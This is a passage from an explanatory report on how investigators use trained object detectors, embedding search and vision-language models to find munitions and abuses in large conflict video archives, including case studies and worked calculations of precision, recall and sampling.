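The 63 false boxes are also hard to interpret. Harvey and LeBrun do not report how many benchmark pictures contained no submunition, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate, which matters because almost every frame in an archive contains none. They acknowledged that their numbers were "entirely dependent on the quality of a test dataset that is not transparently disclosed". They did not publish the dataset because the pictures could reveal sensitive locations and realistic replicas could feed misinformation. They proposed an oversight committee to certify shared benchmarks. Testing is also a problem in neighbouring fields. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reported that a study of baggage scanners had found a shortage of training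 data and a need for clearer testing standards.

In the Binghamton study's first test, the detector found 93% of the mines in images from the dataset used to develop it. On images from an entirely separate collection, it found 24%. A second version, trained on everyday objects as well as mines, fell from 85% to 14%. Precision held up much better, at 74% and 80% on the separate images, so a user who looked only at the hits would have thought that both detectors were working well. VFRAME's benchmark was a harder test than Binghamton's first one, because it used photographs to judge a detector trained largely on rendered images, but it includes only 44 examples from the setting where investigators would use it.

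Developers also choose what a detector should ignore. A 9N235 that has lost its nose and fins is just a metal tube, and VFRAME decided not to search archive footage for tubes because reviewers would get too many false alarms. A mine-clearance team, however, would want to know about every tube. The detector also does not distinguish the 9N235 from the older 9N210. METIS's *9N210*, an entry in a munitions database, describes the two as easy to confuse. A third type, the 3-O-16, is similar in size but trails a ribbon. If its ribbon has burned off and the software labels it 9N235, a reviewer who trusts the label will record the wrong weapon, and anyone who later uses the record to work out who fired it will start from an error.

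Harvey and LeBrun advise setting the threshold to suit the task. A search of millions of videos could begin with hits above 0.90 and continue to those around 0.79 if time permits. A survey of one attack site could start with a much lower threshold, since the area is small and a person can zoom in on anything suspicious.

### How much rendered images can replace

The most detailed recent test of rendered training images concerns landmines seen from drones. In *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026) trained two detectors, RF-DETR and YOLOv11, on sixteen mixtures of real and rendered images. They tested all 32 resulting models on the same 1,320 real images and scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall across all thresholds.

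With only real images, RF-DETR scored 73.1 and YOLOv11 scored 71.4. Replacing half of the real images with rendered ones, with the total kept at 10,756, lowered the scores by less than three points. Replacing all of them lowered RF-DETR's score to 36.5 and YOLOv11's to 23.0. The drop was largest for small targets. With only rendered images, the score for anti-personnel mines fell from 48.3 to 6.9, while the score for anti-tank mines was still 50.6.

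Li and colleagues used a second neural network to make the renders look more like real drone images, but detectors trained on the restyled pictures performed worse than those trained on the plain renders. Even when the restyled pictures made up only 30% of the training set, they lowered one detector's score by 17 points and the other's by 19. Adding every computer-made picture to the full real set raised YOLOv11's score to 76.3 but lowered RF-DETR's to 69.8.

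These numbers don't transfer directly to VFRAME. Li and colleagues rendered their pictures at low resolution and enlarged them, which blurs small mines, and many of their images included a simulated thermal signal. VFRAME worked from a precise scan. Still, the collapse in performance without any real pictures supports VFRAME's decision to photograph replicas, and it suggests that a 3D model alone may not be enough to build a working detector. A group building one should try to find even a few hundred real photographs, then decide how many to reserve for testing, because a photograph used for training can't also be used to test the detector.

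### Searching the Syrian Archive for the RBK-250

In 2022, VFRAME searched the Syrian Archive and found over 1,000 videos of the RBK-250, an air-dropped bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs. The search is the largest published use of such a detector on conflict footage. Ars Electronica, the Austrian arts organisation that gave VFRAME an honorary mention for its work, said the task would otherwise have been impossible.

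The public accounts give the size of the collection and the number of videos found. *Using AI to investigate weapons trafficking and human rights violations*, from Meedan, a non-profit organisation that supported the work, reports around 1,000 videos found and says VFRAME's tools had by then processed about 3.5 million. Neither account gives the threshold, the number of hits reviewers watched or rejected, or any estimate of what the search missed. Reviewers might have watched 1,200 hits or 20,000 to confirm 1,000 videos, and the archive might hold 1,100 videos of the bomb or 5,000.

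The 1,000 videos could also come from far fewer strikes, because some may be reposts or show the same casing. They are still a large set of leads that most investigations could not have found by hand. If the search returned nothing from a particular town, an official could not validly cite that as proof that no RBK-250 fell there.

### The Triple-Chaser grenade

Forensic Architecture, a London research group that uses architectural methods to investigate state violence, tried a similar approach on the Triple-Chaser, a tear-gas grenade made by the American company Safariland. The United States does not routinely publish its tear-gas exports, so photographs of spent grenades are often the only public sign of which countries have bought them. A trained researcher found 173 such photographs in a full working week of searching.

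*Objects of violence* (Kermode, Akturk and colleagues, 2020) describes how the group and the company Element AI trained models to find more images of the grenade. They rendered 700 detailed images of it and 20,000 simpler ones. The software varied the grenade's markings, which differ between countries, and its dirt, scratches and dents. In the simpler scenes it also scattered cubes and spheres that partly hid the grenade, to teach the models to recognise it when only a piece was visible. Training with rendered images gave better results than training without them and took less time. The test set had only about 130 labelled pictures, all found online, according to the project's poster (Kermode, Akturk and Kochetkev, 2019).

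The group also released Mtriage, free software that downloads videos from YouTube, takes one frame per second and scores how likely each frame is to show the object. Reviewers see each video as a timeline on which likely frames appear in red, brighter where the score is higher. Kermode and colleagues used the software to rank the results without fixing a threshold, and reviewers worked down from the top until the hits stopped being correct.

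With ranked results, the user doesn't have to guess a threshold and sees the best leads first. But the stopping point depends on the reviewer's patience. If results 201 to 240 are all wrong, most people will stop, although a grenade photographed in poor light might be at number 300. Investigators should record where they stopped, because nobody has reviewed the results below that point.

Mtriage took a couple of hours to scan the sources that the researcher had searched in a week. The two times are not directly comparable, because the researcher's week included judging each picture, while somebody still had to check the scores Mtriage produced. Kermode and colleagues do not say how many of the 173 images the software found, or how many new ones it found.

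### Tanks at Ilovaisk

Forensic Architecture's second trial was part of its investigation into allegations that Russian forces had fought at Ilovaisk in eastern Ukraine in 2014. An expert on Russia and Ukraine had worked full-time for three weeks and collected 37 YouTube videos that he judged relevant. The group then ran Mtriage with three or four search terms, and in about four hours a single computer downloaded roughly 600 videos and checked their frames for tanks. Comparing these two totals is even more misleading, because the 600 are all the videos the software downloaded, while the 37 are only those the expert judged relevant.

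At 40 hours a week, the expert found about one video every three hours, while the software collected 150 an hour. These rates differ by a factor of nearly 500, but they aren't comparable because an expert had vetted the 37 videos, while the 600 were whatever YouTube returned for the search terms and could have included news reports, video games and tank museums. Picking out the relevant videos is harder than collecting them.

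The software then sorted the 600 videos by how many of their frames seemed to contain a tank, and in less than 20 minutes the same expert found two videos that he had missed in three weeks. Kermode and colleagues call these two videos instrumental to the research. That is a useful gain for little human time, although he might have been slower without the knowledge he had built up in those three weeks.

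The trial would have been much more informative if the group had reported how many of the expert's 37 videos were among the 600 and how near the top of the list they ranked. If 30 of them had appeared in the first hundred, the group would have had evidence that its ranking worked, but if only five had, the two new finds might have been luck. Kermode and colleagues themselves say that two single cases can't replace a larger study. The Ilovaisk trial also didn't test rendered training images. Tanks are common enough in ordinary photographs that the group could use a ready-made classifier trained on those.

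### Cluster munitions in Yemen

Swansea University and the Global Legal Action Network, an organisation that brings human-rights cases to court, applied the method to footage of air strikes in Yemen. McDermott Rees described this project as an aid to human investigators. The team trained a detector on rendered images of a British-made cluster munition and developed secure storage for the footage, so that it could later show a court that nobody had tampered with it.

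In interim findings that Nesta published, the researchers concluded that rendered images could produce a usable detector where few real photographs exist. Experts still had to verify every flagged video, and the researchers were still measuring the detector's accuracy. The detector saved time, but how much depends on its precision, which was not yet clear. If half the flagged videos show the munition, a reviewer watches about two to find one that does, but if only one in 200 does, the search may be little better than watching the videos in order of date.

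The Yemen work also had a narrower legal purpose than a general search for cluster bombs. Finding a British-made munition in footage of a strike raises questions about the weapon's export and use, though its origin alone does not show who dropped it. A wrong identification would be especially damaging because it could put a false accusation against a government or manufacturer before a judge. A detector only shows where to look, so an expert would have to check the object's markings and construction.

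### Detectors since 2023

Much of the recent work is for clearing mines rather than searching archives. Harvey lists work at Tech 4 Tracing from 2023 to 2026 supplying Ukraine's emergency service with printable replicas and detection software. Tech 4 Tracing also offers custom landmine detectors that run offline on a device, and it is building a visual reference table for the markings on small-calibre ammunition. It still offers weapon detectors for video archives and describes their output as leads for investigators, but gives no error rates. UNDP's *AI for demining* (2025) describes a hackathon in Kyiv where about 50 people worked on detecting explosive hazards in drone images.

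Archive investigators can reuse 3D models and replicas from this work. Reusing a finished detector is riskier, because a drone camera points straight down from a steady height, unlike a resident's phone. *Generating Synthetic Image Data with Blender to Address Data Scarcity* (Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen, 2026) combines rendered images with a small number of real ones to recognise military vehicles, which also interest investigators.

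### Do general models now match trained detectors?

A vision-language model needs no training on a particular weapon. A user can ask it whether a frame contains a cluster bomb and get an answer immediately. However, it is less accurate than a trained detector, so developers still use replicas and turntables to produce training images.

Trained detectors were much more accurate than general models on common objects in 2025. Al-Hamadani compared a trained YOLO detector with two general models on 5,000 everyday photographs. YOLO was 91% accurate, compared with 71% for GPT-4 and 69% for Gemini Flash 2.5. On rare specialised equipment, the general models were 25% to 40% accurate, while YOLO scored zero because it had not been trained on those objects. A general model is therefore the better choice for a weapon that has no detector yet, despite its low accuracy.

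A few example images can improve a search. In *Roboflow100-VL*, Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 collections of unusual images, from X-rays to factory defects. They found that a detector trained further on about ten marked examples of each object outperformed a general model given the same examples in its instructions. An investigator with ten good photographs of a grenade may therefore get better results by training a detector on them than by attaching them to a question for a general model.

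General models have since improved. In *DetPO*, Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 20 of those collections and measured a mean average precision of 23.8, compared with 17.2 for the best specialised detector that worked from object names alone. Rewriting the instructions automatically, by showing a model its own mistakes and asking it to make the description more precise, raised Gemini's score to 26.4. These scores are all low, and the specialised detectors in this comparison, unlike VFRAME's, had not been trained on the objects being tested.

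General models still had trouble with small objects in spring 2026. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026), people answered about 85% of the questions correctly and the best model, GPT-5.2, about 59%, while guessing would have scored 25%. Newer models still recognise things much better than they outline them. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them draw the results of classic vision tasks, such as marking the edges of objects. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 65 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 60. Every model earned far more credit for the rough content than for exact boundaries. Imprecise outlines hardly matter for archive search, because a reviewer only needs to find the right video.

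None of these tests used shaky war footage of a rare munition, so they don't show which method would find more 9N235s in an archive. An archive could find out by running both on a few hundred videos its researchers have already checked. General models have probably removed the need to train detectors for tanks, helicopters and other objects common online. For a submunition identified by the shape of a fin, a trained detector is still the safer choice, and it is cheaper for searches that check many frames. By VFRAME's 2021 count, the Syrian Archive amounts to about 497 million images when sampled at one frame per second. Sending them all to a general model would cost about $124,000 at the $0.00025 per image that Al-Hamadani used.

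A trained detector and a general model also work well together. Gare and colleagues drew each predicted box on the picture and asked a general model whether the object was inside it, which pushed false alarms down the ranking. An archive could run a trained detector at a low threshold, to miss as little as possible, and have a general model rank the most doubtful hits last, but it should not let the model delete them. Two programs can make the same mistake about a muddy tube, so even when they agree, a reviewer must watch the clip before the tube counts as a confirmed munition.

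## Searching by description

A trained detector finds only the objects it was trained to find, and many of the things investigators look for are not objects. They may need every clip in which prisoners lie tied up on the ground or a crowd runs from gunfire. Current software lets them type a description of the scene and returns a ranked list of clips. Some tools compare the typed description with an embedding of each clip. Others use a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text, to describe every clip beforehand, and then search those descriptions.

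### Events defined by example

By the mid-2010s, Carnegie Mellon's E-LAMP could search video for events. It split each video into scenes and analysed the middle frame of each, along with the sound, speech and on-screen text. The operator had to define each event by supplying clips of it and of unrelated things, then correcting the results until most were right. According to Aronson, an operator with no examples could first search speech or captions for the Arabic words for a weapon.

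The method was slow, but the operator knew what the search covered. To search for corpses, the researchers defined one as a bloodied, motionless body lying flat with its face visible. Aronson warned that the search had probably missed many bodies with hidden faces or no blood. Someone who types "corpse" into a newer tool gets results at once, but has no such definition and can only guess which bodies the software tends to miss.

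### Comparing embeddings

An investigator might type "people lying face down with their hands tied". The software has already split every video into short clips and computed an embedding, a list of numbers, for each. It turns the investigator's description into a list of the same length. It can compare this list with each clip's because the developers trained the embedding model on millions of captioned pictures, adjusting it until each picture's numbers were close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

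The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. The lists below each have a length of 1, so the division changes nothing.

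| Item | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| The typed sentence | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | |
| Clip A: men on a road, wrists bound | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.96 |
| Clip B: men praying in a courtyard | 0.8, 0, 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Clip C: a convoy of trucks | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.36 |

The sum for Clip A is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The software ranks Clip A first, and the reviewer starts with it.

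Searching by description scales well. Based on VFRAME's 2021 count, the Syrian Archive could be divided into about 16.6 million 30-second clips. If each clip's embedding is 1,000 four-byte numbers, the embeddings would take up about 66 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A workstation can compare a new sentence with all of them in seconds, so an investigator can quickly try ten wordings of a question.

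However, the search ranks clips even when none match the description. If the archive contained no bound prisoners, Clip B would come first. Small details also tend to get lost because one embedding represents the whole clip. The cord around a man's wrists may cover 30 pixels while the men on the road fill the picture, so the query may return clips of people lying down for any reason, including those who are wounded or asleep.

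Embeddings are also often poor at representing who did what to whom. "A soldier beats a prisoner" and "a prisoner beats a soldier" contain the same words, and many models give them nearly identical embeddings, so either query could return both kinds of clip. If the software labels the results with the query, the database may list a man who was defending himself as the attacker.

### Searching written descriptions

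With the other method, the vision-language model might have described Clip A as "Six men lie face down on a road with their hands behind their backs. Two men in green uniforms stand beside them." A keyword search for "tied" would miss the clip because the word is not in the description. Tools therefore often compute embeddings of the descriptions too, which places "hands tied" close to "hands behind their backs".

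Reviewers can read a description to see why a clip came up, and a sentence can distinguish the attacker from the victim. But the search covers only what the model wrote. Thirty seconds of video of a busy street contains hundreds of details, and a description includes perhaps ten, so a search for a boy in a pink shirt will miss him if the description leaves him out.

The model may also describe things that are not in the picture. Because soldiers usually carry rifles, it may write "a soldier holds a rifle" about a man holding a radio. A match with a low similarity score looks like a guess, but this sentence reads like a note by someone who watched the clip. The error may stay in the database for years, and a researcher who later uses the descriptions to count armed men at a checkpoint will include him by mistake.

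An investigator can avoid relying on old descriptions by asking the model a question about each clip, such as "Are anyone's hands tied?" This directs the model to the detail that matters, but every new question requires another pass through the footage. At the $0.0012 per request that GDELT paid to check news broadcasts, asking one question about all 16.6 million clips would cost about $20,000, and more if the images had to be large enough to show a cord. It makes sense to use embeddings to narrow the archive to a few thousand clips and ask the question only about those. Checking 5,000 clips would cost about $6, but the embeddings may leave out a relevant clip.

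### Why software should not search for "violations"

Between 2017 and 2019, a group at the University of Essex tried a more ambitious kind of search, in which software would recognise human-rights violations themselves.

For *Detection of Human Rights Violations in Images* (2017), Kalliatakis, Ehsan and colleagues collected 100 pictures each of child labour, child soldiers, police violence and refugees. For police violence, Google and Bing returned 381 images for terms such as "police brutality", but only 26 were usable, so the researchers added the other 74 by hand. Their best network reached a mean average precision of 88.1%. But every picture in the test belonged to one of the four categories, so the score shows that the network could tell refugees from child soldiers, but not whether it could find either among ordinary pictures.

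For a harder test in 2018, the group gathered 3,050 images, mostly frames from Human Rights Watch videos. The images covered eight categories of violation and a ninth for "no violation". In *Exploring object-centric and scene-centric CNN features and their complementarity* (2018), Kalliatakis, Ehsan and colleagues report that the best network correctly classified 35% of 270 test pictures from the web, compared with 11% for guessing. They also set up a website where anyone could upload a photo and receive the three most likely violations, with scores such as "child labour 0.771".

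The low accuracy was partly due to old technology, and today's models would do better. The larger problem is that the categories depend on facts a picture cannot show. The group's definition of "displaced populations" includes denying asylum seekers a fair hearing, and its definition of "child marriage" depends on the age of the bride or groom. When the researchers mapped which parts of one picture had led to the label "displaced populations", they found that one network had relied on people's heads and another on the shelters behind them. A camp where refugees are safe can have the same shelters as one whose residents face deportation.

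In *GET-AID*, Kalliatakis, Ehsan and colleagues (2019) tried to infer abuse from how people in a picture seemed to feel. Their software estimated how pleasant each person's emotion was and how much control the person seemed to have, on scales from 1 to 10, and averaged the results over the picture. For each point above 5.5, it lowered the probability of abuse by 0.11. For example, a picture of a child at a loom might have a 0.60 probability of child labour. If the child smiles at the camera and scores 7.5 for pleasantness, the probability falls by 0.22 to 0.38, and the software reports no child labour.

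On average, the adjustment lowered accuracy from 58% to 54% for child labour and from 67% to 61% for displaced people, where guessing would have got 50%. Kalliatakis and colleagues emphasised a different measure, the share of pictures for which the software was at least 85% confident. For child labour, this rose from 52% to 65%. Higher confidence combined with lower accuracy is a problem for anyone who uses the confidence score to decide what to check.

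Whether an act is a violation is a legal question that depends mostly on facts outside the frame. A video may show an officer hitting a man with a baton, but whether the blow was unlawful depends on what the man had done, whether he was still a threat, and what else the officer could have tried. A destroyed apartment block may be evidence of a war crime or of a lawful attack on a command post, depending on who was inside and what the attacker knew. A better model cannot supply these facts, because the camera did not record them.

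A filter that learned to associate violations with tents, mud and crying faces would direct investigators to footage of poor and chaotic places and away from footage of a clean corridor in a detention centre. This bias would matter even if the software only sorted material for review. Kalliatakis and colleagues wrote that such systems narrow down what analysts must examine and do not produce evidence, and a rough "violation" score might still bring the worst clips to the top. But reviewers could not easily correct for the bias, because the label doesn't show them what the filter has left out.

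An exception is when the legal category depends on words in the recording. New York courts sort police encounters with the public into levels, from a request for information up to an arrest, based partly on what the officer says. Stanford Law School's *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (2026) reports that models could reliably distinguish the levels from transcripts of body-camera audio, and proposes using the results to choose footage for people to review.

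### The Bangladesh Protest Archive

The Bangladesh Protest Archive shows how investigators can use general models without having them judge what is unlawful. WITNESS, an organisation that supports the use of video in human-rights work, and Activate Rights, a Bangladeshi digital-rights collective, created the archive after the 2024 uprising against Sheikh Hasina's government. The two groups and the independent news organisation Netra News used the VSIN platform to reconstruct the violence in Uttara, a district of Dhaka. Eron and colleagues, from Netra News, WITNESS and VSIN, describe the method.

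Grouping the duplicates saved the researchers from paying a model to analyse the same scene several times. They then built a workflow, a chart in which each box holds a question and the model that answers it. The answers determine which questions come next. One question might be whether uniformed people appear in a video. If they do, the next questions are about what they are doing and whether they use weapons. If not, the workflow skips those questions, which saves money.

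Branching also makes early mistakes more serious, because a wrong "no" at the start removes a video from every later question, and nobody sees that those questions were never asked. Suppose that 100 videos show police firing, and the model recognises uniforms in 90 of them and the firing in 85% of those 90. The workflow then finds about 76 of the 100. The choice of question matters as much as the model's accuracy. In Bangladesh, both police and government supporters attacked protesters, and a workflow that asks about weapons only for people in uniform would never check for a gunman in a T-shirt. An archive can limit this problem by asking the most important questions about every file.

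The platform also divided the videos into 30-second clips, and Google's Gemini described each one. VSIN indexed these descriptions alongside the sound and pictures, so a typed search draws on both methods. Eron and colleagues give "train tracks" and "pink shirt" as example searches. The results are timestamps that take the researcher to the matching moment in each video. A researcher reconstructing an event might have a video of a wounded man in a pink shirt beside a railway line. These two searches may lead to footage of the same man a few minutes earlier, filmed by someone else.

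The team found the object detector particularly useful because it gave them the timestamps of the weapons it detected. Face and voice matching let researchers find a person's repeated appearances without naming them. Gemini sometimes suggested the wrong location because it took a sign too literally.

Researchers reviewed the results and marked the accurate ones in the platform, and a person had to verify every finding. Eron and colleagues warn that a wrong description of what someone did may misdirect the whole investigation. They add that reading a description before watching the clip might influence the researcher.

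### Protester or rioter

A system prompt is an instruction that the user sends to a model with every request. Eron and colleagues use two of them to show how much the instruction can affect a description. One begins "Act as a human rights researcher documenting the Bangladesh student uprising" and instructs the model to give objective descriptions without judgement. The other begins "Act as an analyst documenting threats to public order during civil unrest" and instructs it to focus on illegal activity, damaged property and threats to the security forces. Given the same video, the model may call a man a "protester" under the first prompt and a "rioter" or "criminal" under the second.

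This affects search results as well as the wording of the descriptions. An archive whose descriptions say "rioter" will return fewer clips for "protester", and the descriptions of those clips may omit the policeman's baton because the prompt directed attention to the broken window. Two organisations could index the same footage with the same model but different prompts and find different events in it. Even the prompt that requests objectivity is not neutral, since its text describes the events as an uprising before the model processes the video.

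Eron and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask about observable details. A model may be able to tell that someone appears to be in handcuffs, but whether the arrest was lawful is a question for a person who knows the law and the circumstances. In practice this means breaking a legal question into things a camera can record:

| Question for a person to decide | Questions to put to the model |
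|---|---|
| Was this arrest unlawful? | Is anyone in handcuffs? Is anyone leading or dragging another person? |
| Did police use excessive force? | Does anyone strike a person with an object? Is that person standing or on the ground? |
| Are these people rioting? | Is anyone throwing something? What is it? |
| Was this a strike on a hospital? | Is a building damaged? What do the signs on it say? |

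In the Bangladesh investigation, the team used AI to look for locations, signs, police, weapons, gunshots, smoke and crowds. A reviewer can check each of these by watching the clip. Reviewers with opposite politics should usually agree on them, even if they disagree about whether a crowd was rioting.

Human Rights Watch followed a similar approach in Brazil, with body-camera recordings from a police raid in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025 that left 122 people dead. Its staff had about 4,400 hours of footage, which would have taken half a year to watch without a break. *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) describes how the staff trained a model to find moments when something covered the lens of a recording camera. Because the lens was clear, the model missed an officer who had picked the lock of a house, taken off his camera and left it outside for over an hour. So the staff trained another model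 to find scenes that stay the same for a long time. They documented more than 250 obstructions in all.

A search for killings would have found nothing, because the footage Human Rights Watch reviewed showed none. The covered lens was a much better target. It is easy to define, software can detect it, and it often coincided with an arrest, a shootout or officers entering a home. But a covered lens does not prove that someone meant to hide something. Human Rights Watch says it is unclear why one officer covered his camera, although prosecutors later charged him with tampering. The unattended camera also shows that a search for observable signs finds only those somebody has thought to look for.

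### Ranking posts by their text

Videos on social media usually come with text that may describe the event better than the footage does. For example, a Telegram post might read "They hit the market again, three people in hospital" above a 12-second clip of smoke behind some roofs. The text gives reason to think that civilians were hurt, which neither an embedding nor a description of the clip would do.

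From February 2022 to September 2025, staff and volunteers at Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts with publicly available material, collected and geolocated more than 2,500 incidents of civilian harm in Ukraine. As part of that effort, according to Bellingcat's *How to Use AI to Help Find Civilian Harm* (2026), they tested a machine-learning model that ranks Telegram posts by how likely they are to contain such an incident. The model computes this probability from the language of each post, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a university in Mexico. Investigators read the highest-ranked posts first, open the attached videos, and verify the incidents themselves.

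Using a model to rank posts by how well their text matches a description can find posts that keyword searches miss because of slang or misspellings. It also takes less computing than analyzing video, because a post's text contains far less data, and it spares researchers some graphic footage. But the model ranks posts by what their text claims, which may not match what the video shows. An old explosion from another city, reposted with the caption "children killed in today's strike", is likely to rank highly. A mother's video of a ruined bedroom with no caption will rank near the bottom, and so may a post that names only a street.

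Transcripts of speech can also be searched. In the study of New York body-camera footage, reviewers who used language models to select recordings could find over half of the undocumented stops while watching a quarter of the footage, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research. That is roughly twice what they would have found by watching a random quarter, though they would still have missed perhaps as many as half of the stops. The method will probably work less well on war footage, because a police officer wears the microphone, while the people who matter in a phone video are often across the street from the phone.

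Searches of text and searches of pictures fail in different ways, so an archive benefits from running both and reviewing the top results from each. If it combines the two scores, a clip that scores very high on one and low on the other may rank too low for anyone to watch.

### How often general models misread a picture

Asking a model only about observable details removes the legal judgement, but the model can still get the details wrong. The closest test to an investigator's situation used police body-camera video. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* reports that in one case out of four, the models could not identify basic details such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, attributed the failures to training on staged, well-lit, clear video, whereas real recordings are grainy, blurred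 and fast. Phone footage from a street battle has the same defects. A good workflow asks about these same details, so an archive that relied on the models' answers alone could lose a substantial part of its evidence.

Newer models are very capable but still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Given several tries, the models could solve nearly all of the questions, but their answers varied considerably from one try to the next and between slightly different versions of the same question. The inconsistency was concentrated in basic visual perception, where more reasoning time helped only a little. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on skills such as reading text, counting and following a moving object, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people do easily.

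Models can nevertheless be better than people at some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra answered 94% of the questions about relative position correctly and people answered 87%, though they did not all get the same questions. A model may therefore be good at judging which of two men stood closer to a vehicle and still miss a pistol that one of them was holding.

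An inconsistent model can answer "yes" and later "no" to the same question about the same clip. If the errors are random, it helps to ask three times and keep every clip that gets at least one "yes". A model that randomly missed a drawn gun 10% of the time would miss it all three times in only one of every 1,000 clips. But if the gun is only four blurred pixels wide, the model will probably miss it every time. Sharper frames, or a crop around the officer's hand, are then more likely to help than more attempts.

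Standard tests of video retrieval also make typed searches look better than they are. In a common version, the software has to match 1,000 short clips to 1,000 captions, each written by a person looking at the clip. Every caption therefore has a correct clip, but an investigator's query may have none, and the archive is far larger. A clip that ranked tenth out of 1,000 would rank about 166,000th among the Syrian Archive's 16.6 million if it kept the same relative position.

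A larger archive will also have more invented details in its descriptions. If a model mentioned a gun that was not there in one description out of 200, the same archive would contain 83,000 descriptions of imaginary guns. Eron and colleagues warn that a model's own estimate of its certainty is not a reliable way to identify such errors. A reviewer can check any one clip by watching it, usually in less than a minute.

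## Measuring what a search finds and misses

An investigator can watch one hit in a minute or two, but also needs to know how many hits are wrong and how many relevant videos the software missed. In a hypothetical archive of 1,000,000 videos, 1,000 show a particular munition, a base rate of 0.1%. The search software flags 90% of those videos (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (its false positive rate).

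### Why most hits are wrong

The software flags 900 of the 1,000 relevant videos. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 irrelevant ones, which is 9,990. Only about 8% of the hits show the munition, even though the software handles 99% of the irrelevant videos correctly. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth helps a great deal:

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct hits | 900 | 900 |
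| False hits | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8% | 47% |
| Viewing time at 2.5 minutes per hit | 454 hours | 79 hours |

To reach 90% precision, the software could flag only about one in every 10,000 irrelevant videos. The 97% precision on VFRAME's 9N235 benchmark would drop steeply in an archive like this one, where the munition is much rarer.

False hits waste reviewers' time, and any that reviewers approve by mistake end up in the evidence. Suppose that a search of a million videos finds 900 relevant ones, and that reviewers wrongly approve one false hit in 100. At a false positive rate of 1%, about 100 irrelevant videos join the 900 relevant ones, so a tenth of the confirmed collection is false, and any of those videos may later be used to support an accusation. At a rate of 0.1%, reviewers wrongly approve only about 10.

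### How errors per frame add up

Developers often measure false alarms per frame, but reviewers receive whole videos. A typical Syrian Archive video has 4,500 frames. At one false alarm per 10,000 frames, the chance that such a video produces none is 0.9999^4,500, or about 64%, so about 36% of irrelevant videos would produce at least one. In the example archive, the search would wrongly flag about 362,000 videos, and precision would fall to about 0.25%.

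This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but a drainpipe that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger one in the next. If false alarms always came in runs of 45 frames, or a second and a half of video, the same rate per frame would affect only about 1% of videos. The real figure depends on the footage, so developers should count false alarms per video, using ordinary videos from the archive.

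Sampling fewer frames also reduces false alarms. With 38 frames per video, the chance of a false hit drops to about 0.4%, but the software will miss more objects that appear only briefly. Some tools report an object only if it shows up in several neighbouring frames. This removes false hits that last a single frame, but not persistent ones like the drainpipe, and it can also remove a real bomb casing that the camera passed in half a second.

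### Sampling the unflagged videos

The software left 989,110 videos unflagged, including the 100 it missed. Nobody will watch all the unflagged videos, but a reviewer can watch a random sample of them.

Suppose the reviewer watches 3,000 of the unflagged videos and finds nothing relevant. If a share *p* of the unflagged videos were relevant, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 3,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of *n* sampled videos is relevant, one can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/*n*. Here the limit is 0.1% of the 989,110 unflagged videos, or about 989 missed videos. Recall could therefore be as low as 900 out of 1,889, or 48%.

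To show a recall of 90%, the investigator would have to establish that no more than 100 relevant videos remain. That would mean watching a sample of about 30,000 videos and finding none that are relevant, which would take 1,250 hours, nearly three times as long as it took to watch the hits. The software's recall would also need to be well above 90% for it to have a fair chance of passing this test. If exactly 100 relevant videos remained, a sample of 30,000 would contain three on average and would contain none only one time in 20.

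If a sample of 3,000 videos contains one relevant video, the estimate is even less certain. The best estimate is 330 missed videos and a recall of 73%, but the 95% limit is about 1,560 missed videos, which would mean a recall of 37%. The video itself may be more useful than the estimate. If it was filmed at night, the investigator can search the other night footage at a lower threshold.

### Cheaper estimates and their weaknesses

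Stratified sampling divides the unflagged videos into groups and samples some groups more heavily. The obvious way to divide them is by score, since a video just below the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one near zero. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed videos are among the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged videos. A random sample of 2,500 from this group would contain about four of them, enough for a rough estimate. A random sample of the same size from all the unflagged videos would most likely contain none.

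That leaves 939,110 videos with lower scores. If the reviewer samples 500 of these and finds nothing, there could still be more than 5,600 missed videos by the rule of three. Stratifying by score therefore measures near misses well but does little to rule out videos the software failed on completely, such as footage of a munition half buried in mud.

Outside information, such as when a munition was first used, can reduce the sampling needed to measure recall. If 400,000 of the unflagged videos went online before anyone had used the munition, they cannot show it, and the number of clean samples needed to establish 90% recall falls from about 30,000 to about 17,700.

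Seeding takes even less work. Staff add videos they already know to be relevant, run the search, and count how many it flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, its recall on videos of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%.

Known videos used as seeds to test a search tend to be easy to detect. Staff know about them because the picture is clear, the post went viral, or an earlier search with similar software found them. A detector that finds 90% of these may find only half of the rest. Videos that came from a witness or a direct submission make better seeds, because nobody needed a search to find them. Developers must keep seeds, like any test material, out of the training set.

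### How lawyers check machine-assisted document review

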